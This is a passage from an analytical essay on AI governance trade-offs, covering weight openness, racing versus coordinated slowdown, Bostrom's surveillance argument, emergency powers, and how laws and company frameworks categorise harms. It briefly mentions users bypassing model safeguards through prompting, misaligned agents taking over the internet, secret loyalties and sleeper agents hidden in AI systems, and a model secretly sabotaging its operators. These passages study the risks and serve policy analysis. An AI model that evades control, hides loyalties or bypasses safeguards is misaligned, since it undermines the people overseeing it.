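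The same permanence is the main argument for restricting publication. If a published model turned out to help terrorists design a pandemic, nobody could recall the copies. An analyst concerned only with extinction would therefore restrict any model that might have this ability, while one concerned only with tyranny would be much more reluctant to do so.

Neither policy fully achieves its own purpose. An autocrat can download an open model and use it to watch dissidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that restricted models also give dangerous help, because users can often bypass their safeguards through prompting. The paper comes from MIRI and supports a worldwide halt, but this observation is about models already on sale.

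As a compromise, Forethought suggests requiring a developer that is far ahead to sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a rival with the same number of chips could close a tenfold gap in about two years. The sale would limit the leader's power without making the weights available to everyone, including terrorists, though thieves could target each new holder. Forethought thinks, based on argument rather than a trial, that measures like this could make it very unlikely that one project gains a decisive advantage.

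People disagree partly because they have different models in mind. The benefits of openness come mostly from models that are useful to ordinary people, while the worst dangers come from a few abilities, such as designing pathogens. A rule that delayed only the models with those abilities would restrict freedom less than a general ban, but someone would have to test models for them before release and have the authority to block it.

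### Racing autocracies or slowing down together

In January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. One of the main reasons Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives for staying ahead is that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to use it to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

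In September, Amodei put more weight on caution in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, without halting training, and thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

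His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

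Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead, so he presents the plan as protection against both loss of control and autocracy. Whether it would protect against both depends on how large the lead is. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, written after the essay, Alberto considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the western lead.

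Some critics think any slowdown is too risky. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Chinese commentators made the opposite complaint. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly. Each side suspects that a slowdown would help the other, which is a serious obstacle to the third step.

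Other critics question whether losing the AI race to China would be as dangerous as claimed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered.

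An invented calculation shows how much depends on his question about domination. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of AI takeover and a 10% chance that an autocracy ends up ahead if there is no takeover. Slowing down cuts the risk of takeover to 12% but raises the autocracy's chance to 25%. Let *q* be the probability that an autocratic lead becomes a permanent worldwide tyranny, and assume for simplicity that a democratic lead never does. The total risk is

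0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 × *q* if they race, and 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 × *q* if they slow down.

Racing is safer than slowing down only if *q* is above about 57%. If *q* is 10%, slowing down reduces the total risk from about 21% to about 14%. The assumption about democracies favours racing, because a democracy that won could also suffer a coup.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The second step might also need an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. This would reduce the pressure to race, but could also help a few leading companies keep out newcomers, weakening competition, which is one of the main checks on their power.

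Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on this scale require a body that more than one group of countries sees as legitimate. The first step would be a United Nations process for verifying what frontier developers do. A body that included autocracies would look less like a cartel of rich democracies, but it would also give some governments that already oppress their people a say over technology that could make their rule permanent.

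### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Surveillance is the most extreme case of this trade-off. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody knew in advance that making one would be hard.

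His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing very serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably solve the worst conflicts of interest between states.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

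Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group and would not be deterred by punishment. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, about 80 attacks would still succeed.

He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or around 1% of world output. He thinks dangers that arise between states would also require an institution strong enough to make governments comply.

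Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He leaves open whether such safeguards would work in practice.

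In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis provides a reason for mass surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't judge whether mass surveillance is justified overall, although people often read the paper as a call for it. In an exchange under the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critic accepts that Bostrom claims no more than this, but still rejects the claim that the hypothesis provides a reason for mass surveillance.

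In the main version of the vulnerable world hypothesis, "devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, but not from a surveillance state that nobody could remove. Bostrom's earlier work ranks existential catastrophes above all others, and by that standard, accepting much risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a recoverable disaster would usually be a mistake. Accepting that risk is easier to justify under the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a new technology causes an existential catastrophe, or for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

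In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that repression may create the people surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He would rather reduce the appeal of totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance, to identify those that could destroy civilization before anyone invents them.

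His main illustration is fictional, so it can't show how large the effect would be. If surveillance stopped 99% of attackers, repression would have to increase their number more than a hundredfold for more attacks to get through than with no surveillance. But if a single attack could end civilisation, even a small increase in attackers could be fatal, because no system stops everyone.

Narrower monitoring might be enough for AI. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Few people own the computers that inspectors would watch, so ordinary citizens would notice little.

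That would not last if algorithms kept improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that needed 16 chips would need about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore also want to ban some AI research, and to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. The restrictions on research would heavily burden a small group but protect everyone else's privacy.

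The same paper concedes that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is far more dangerous because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This fits poorly with the paper's main argument. If developers are unlikely to align a superintelligence, the present course is unlikely to end with anyone controlling it. In the earlier calculation with a 10% chance of alignment, the risk of tyranny was only 2%. So under pessimistic assumptions about alignment, the agreement could raise the risk of tyranny and still be worthwhile, because it would prevent so many deaths.

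### Emergency powers

Fear of AI can also increase the danger of tyranny, whether or not the fear is justified. An article in New Humanist argues that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that fear can then "harden law into tyranny". This can happen without anyone planning it, because officials who sincerely believe that everyone might die will find it hard to justify waiting for a parliamentary debate.

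New Humanist calls for AI laws that are open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope, and reversible. It notes that neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress created its country's AI safety institute, though so far these institutes only make recommendations. It praises the European Union's AI Act because elected bodies voted on it and it includes a right to complain, but criticises it for lacking strict sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

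The article gives no example of a government using emergency powers because of AI, so its warning draws on the general history of emergencies, not on evidence about AI policy. It also notes that the investor Peter Thiel, who warned early about fear-driven regulation, owns stakes in AI companies. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but doesn't make it wrong.

Bostrom also worries about panic, but he thinks instead that governments should consider preparing early, because a system might take years to build and a new danger might leave only days to respond. The two positions are compatible if governments write limits into emergency laws before they need those laws.

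Sunset clauses can make a ban on superintelligence less likely to last. If a ban came up for renewal every five years, with a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would need five renewals to last thirty years, and its chance of getting all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That might be too low for someone who thinks alignment will take decades, though each renewal would also be a chance to remove the enforcers, which someone who fears them might welcome.

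### Measures that serve several aims

Some measures may reduce several dangers at once. Forethought recommends looking for measures that would help whether there is one AGI project or many, such as reliable ways to keep secret loyalties out of AI systems, and research into better information security.

Checks for secret loyalties could help prevent both takeover and tyranny because they might reveal a system's hidden aims, whether an executive planted them or they arose by accident in training. The experiments with sleeper agents don't show that inspectors could find a loyalty that a skilled insider had tried to hide, and Forethought cites no test of a process for preventing such loyalties.

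Outside audits could uncover careless safety work as well as abuses by a company's leaders. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervision shows that such access is practical, but it may not be enough, since examiners working inside large American banks did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. The evaluators' effectiveness would depend largely on whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission, and on who could dismiss them.

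Companies could also publish the rules they train their models to follow. Outsiders could then check whether the rules require a model to put the law above the chief executive's orders, and researchers could look for differences between the rules and the model's behaviour, which might be signs of misalignment or tampering. But a company could publish one set of rules and train on another, so auditors would still have to inspect the training itself.

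Information security makes it harder for terrorists and foreign autocrats to steal a model, but it also gives executives an excuse to keep access to themselves. Audits create the opposite problem, because every evaluator with access is another person who could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of verifying the agreement they propose.

None of these measures does much about the loss of human purpose. A model that passes every audit could still take over the work that makes a nurse feel needed. Slowing AI development could help more, by giving people time to adapt and decide which tasks they want to keep.

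A measure that reduces every danger can still be a worse choice than one that increases some of them. Suppose that audits would cut the risk of extinction in the opening example from 10% to 9.5%, and the risk of tyranny from 5% to 4.5%. The audits would help however the two dangers were weighted, whereas the central authority would do harm under some weightings. But if tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the authority would lower the weighted total to 11.5%, while the audits would lower it only to 11.75%. People who disagree about how bad tyranny is could still agree to adopt the audits first.

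## Which harms laws, company policies and funders cover

Government and AI company rules cover weapons and loss of control in detail but barely mention seizures of power. None of the laws or company frameworks compared here has a category for the loss of human purpose.

### The categories in force

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest list of harms. It draws on more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, malfunctions include a possible loss of control, and systemic risks include "risks to human autonomy" and effects on jobs.

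The International AI Safety Report 2026 has no separate heading for seizure of power or state repression. Either could count as malicious use, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes, and it doesn't require anyone to act on the harms it covers.

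The European Union's AI Act imposes duties and defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Recital 110, an introductory passage, also lists harm to "democratic processes".

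The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include privacy, democratic processes and "concentration of power". They have to assess one of these further only if they conclude that it is systemic, which gives them some discretion over concentrated power that they don't have over loss of control.

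California's *SB 53* (2025) regulates "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
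- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment that gave the act its current form, introduced as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition.

The threshold of 50 deaths is far below anything researchers call catastrophic. Grey and Segerie's threshold of 800 million people is 16 million times higher. A low threshold makes sense for a law about safety reports, because regulators want to hear about a danger before it kills millions. But the definition therefore treats a disaster with 51 deaths the same as human extinction. The European code comes closer to the idea of existential risk, because companies consider, among other characteristics, whether a harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse".

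The two states' definition excludes most forms of oppression. A government could imprison every opposition politician without killing anyone or damaging any property. Gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition because it has no "single incident". If police drones killed 60 protesters, the killings could meet the definition if the drones chose their targets without meaningful human oversight, but probably would not if an officer approved each target.

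Both states also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion may reflect the limits on what an American state can regulate, and it doesn't protect unlawful acts. But a government that controlled the legislature could make much of its repression lawful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion outside this framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in Europe and California. It uses the European code's four specified risks and the American figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

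The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the frameworks of other companies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation and misalignment. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so the table shows both companies' policies as they stood in 2025.

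| Document | Mass death | AI takeover | Seizure of power | State repression | Loss of agency or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes: "biological and chemical risks" | Yes: "possible loss of control" | No separate heading | No separate heading | Agency: "risks to human autonomy" |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes: CBRN "attacks or accidents" | Yes: losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | An example to consider: "concentration of power" | Partly: "risks to fundamental rights" | Not named, but could fall under "society as a whole" |
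| California and New York | Yes: "more than 50 people" | Yes, if enough harm results: "evading the control" of developer or user | No | No, and "lawful activity of the federal government" is excluded | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Yes: "greater than 50 fatalities" | Yes: "evading the controls of a model developer or user" | Partly: "undermine democratic processes" | Only where it involves manipulation | No |
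| Anthropic, 2025 version | Yes, through CBRN weapons | Partly, through automated AI research | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Yes, through weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, through misalignment | Partly, through manipulation | No | No |

"Yes" in the takeover column means that a document covers loss of control, which is broader than takeover. Loss of control would include, for example, a model that escaped its developer and did some damage before engineers caught it, without taking over anything.

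### What a category requires

When a harm has its own category, someone usually has to test for it, decide how much risk is acceptable and tell a regulator about it. Under the European code, a company that identifies a systemic risk has to estimate how likely and severe it is, set criteria for accepting it, and use them to decide whether to proceed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies must also make particular people responsible for the risk and give them resources, send the EU's AI Office a report before the model goes on sale, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

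The code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluators should have enough time, at least 20 business days for most risks, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent evaluators have to take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

California's law relies more on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they address that risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within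 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The amended New York bill allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the New York bill's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Both states let companies set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be, but require them to be honest about whether they keep to those thresholds. If a harm falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, a company can leave it out of the framework and the quarterly summaries without breaking these laws.

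A company's own threshold can have larger effects. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was about to release. According to OpenAI's *Responding next frontier critical cyber capabilities*, a Critical model could, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some work because of this finding. OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

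OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Restricting access means that only a few people have a powerful tool, and no category in OpenAI's framework requires anyone to assess that effect.

Recent changes have mostly strengthened the rules on loss of control. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the most capable training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring written evidence of safety before any such run continues, with guidelines that include how to investigate misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that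 models must now pass a safety review at each stage from research to public release. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI made these changes after the attack on Hugging Face, but no AI-assisted coup has given companies a similar reason to write rules about using AI to seize power.

### Two models under the same framework

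OpenAI's governance framework shows what the difference between categories means in practice. Suppose the company has trained two models. One could help someone with basic training in biology produce a known pathogen. The other is very good at planning and analysing records, and an interior ministry wants to use it to remove the government's opponents. The model would identify the judges, officers and journalists most likely to resist, find something to charge each of them with, and schedule the arrests so that nobody could organise a response.

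| Step | Model that could help design a weapon | Model that could help remove opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Find the category | CBRN | None fits well |
| Estimate the harm | An outbreak could easily kill more than 50 people | Thousands of arrests might kill nobody and damage no property |
| Test before release | Evaluations of biological skills, checked by experts | No set test |
| Compare with a threshold | Tier 2 if it helps novices make known threats, tier 3 if it helps experts make highly dangerous new ones | No tiers |
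| Decide on release | OpenAI doesn't release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Nothing in the risk tiers blocks release |
| Watch it afterwards | Monitoring and incident reports | General monitoring, which might detect the ministry's requests |

The category closest to the ministry's model is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy. It would apply if the ministry also used the model for propaganda, but drawing up a list of people to arrest doesn't manipulate anyone. Even for propaganda, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has no tiers, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

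Loss of control doesn't apply either, because the model does what the ministry tells it to. The model would come closer to OpenAI's definition of a loss of control by secretly sabotaging the arrests than by carrying them out.

OpenAI's staff could still treat the purge as a severe harm, because the framework says that severe harms "include" events with more than 50 deaths but doesn't limit them to such events. But someone would have to raise the issue. With the weapon, by contrast, staff have to explain why the risk is acceptable before they release the model.

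Some of this difference is justified. Few people need to know how to make a pathogen, so testers can check a model for that ability directly. A purge requires the same skills that a hospital uses to plan shifts or a newspaper uses to search public records, so testing for them before release would flag almost every capable model. The danger depends on who is using the model and for what, which a company can learn only from its customers' identity and behaviour.

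Monitoring, however, works only while the company can see how customers use the model. A ministry that ran the model on its own secure computers could hide its requests, and a company might not want to challenge its own government. A test could at least show whether a model refuses clearly illegal orders, or whether it treats one politician's orders differently from another's. Such tests would not measure how capable the model is, so they would not fit easily into tiers based on capability.

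The ministry's model would get somewhat more attention under the European code. A provider would have to consider concentrated power and fundamental rights when listing possible risks. But it could argue that the danger wasn't "specific to high-impact capabilities", since an older and weaker model could also search records and compile a list. That argument is strongest for ordinary repression, which needs only modest AI, and would be much weaker for a system that could replace an army.

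### Other rules against oppression

An act that a safety framework doesn't cover may still be illegal. The European Union's AI Act aims to protect democracy and the rule of law as well as safety. It prohibits practices such as harmful social scoring, predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime, and building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

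These bans apply to users as well as developers, and to simple as well as advanced systems, so they cover the ordinary tools of repression better than any rule about frontier models. Their main weakness is that the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to watch its opponents would probably call them a threat to national security.

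Human-rights law covers oppression whatever technology a government uses. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have ratified, protects people from arbitrary arrest and guarantees freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and the right to vote in genuine elections. The ministry's purge would violate several of these rights. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, systematic persecution of a political group can also be a crime against humanity.

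Enforcement is much weaker. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and neither China nor the United States belongs to the court. Governments can also suspend some of the covenant's rights in a public emergency. A regime with a loyal automated army could ignore the courts. Human-rights law acts mostly after the harm, while frontier safety rules try to prevent a dangerous model from reaching users.

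Companies' usage policies could stop the ministry sooner. Anthropic's 2025 policy prohibited customers from using its models for censorship and several kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's 2025 policies banned social scoring. If the ministry had to use a company's servers, the company could detect a violation and close the account.

A usage policy is a contract with customers, and the company can change it or grant an exception. It also doesn't protect against the company's own executives, who are most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios. OpenAI's rule against unacceptable biological risk is similarly voluntary, but California requires the company to follow its published framework on catastrophic risk. The state's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include a political purge, so this requirement wouldn't cover a promise about political repression.

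The ministry would therefore face many rules, but none requires a test for this kind of harm before release. People who lose their sense of purpose have even less protection. Labour law can soften the loss of a job, and the European code's mention of society as a whole might cover a general loss of human agency. But no prohibition or threshold directly addresses the loss of purpose or agency.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

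Funders can pay for work that no law requires. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, a large American funder that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, compare problems by asking how much good it would do to solve them, how few resources already go to them, and how much difference extra resources would make. The usual names for these are scale (or importance), neglectedness and tractability. In the version that 80,000 Hours has popularised, they multiply together:

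good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar).

The terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. If the world spent $200 million a year on preventing AI takeover and $10 million on preventing extreme concentration of power, an extra $1 million would raise spending on the first by 0.5% and on the second by 10%. The table adds invented figures for scale and tractability.

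| | AI takeover | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (good done by solving 1%) | 10 | 4 |
| Tractability (percentage solved by 1% more spending) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Neglectedness (percentage increase from $1 million) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good done by an extra $1 million | 0.25 | 0.8 |

In this example, concentrated power is the smaller and harder problem, but an extra $1 million does about three times as much good there because so little money goes to it. This advantage disappears if tractability is below about 0.006. Few people can estimate tractability that precisely for a problem hardly anyone has worked on, and a field may also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

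Neglectedness also depends on how a funder defines the categories. A funder who treats both dangers as a single problem called "AI risk" counts $210 million of spending, to which an extra $1 million adds less than 0.5%. This hides the neglect of concentrated power. Another funder might count spending on courts, election offices and newspapers, because they protect people against tyranny. That spending far exceeds $10 million, so the problem would not seem neglected, though little of the money prepares those institutions for automated armies.

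80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover above concentrated power but lists them as separate problems, which gives concentrated power more prominence than any of the company frameworks do. The best problem for a particular person to work on can differ from this ranking. A constitutional lawyer, for example, may achieve more on concentrated power than on technical alignment.

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, under its old name, invited applications for about $40 million of research on technical AI safety, with topics such as detecting deceptive behaviour and understanding the inner workings of models. Most of that work bears on misalignment. A study of how legislatures should control automated armies would not have fitted the call, though the organisation also funds work on AI policy. The $40 million covers only one programme, so it doesn't show how Coefficient Giving divides its money between preventing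 AI takeover and preventing tyranny.

Even a full list of grants would not settle how neglected AI takeover and concentrated power each are, because some projects, such as research on detecting secret loyalties, address both. How neglected each problem appears depends partly on which one a funder records these grants under.
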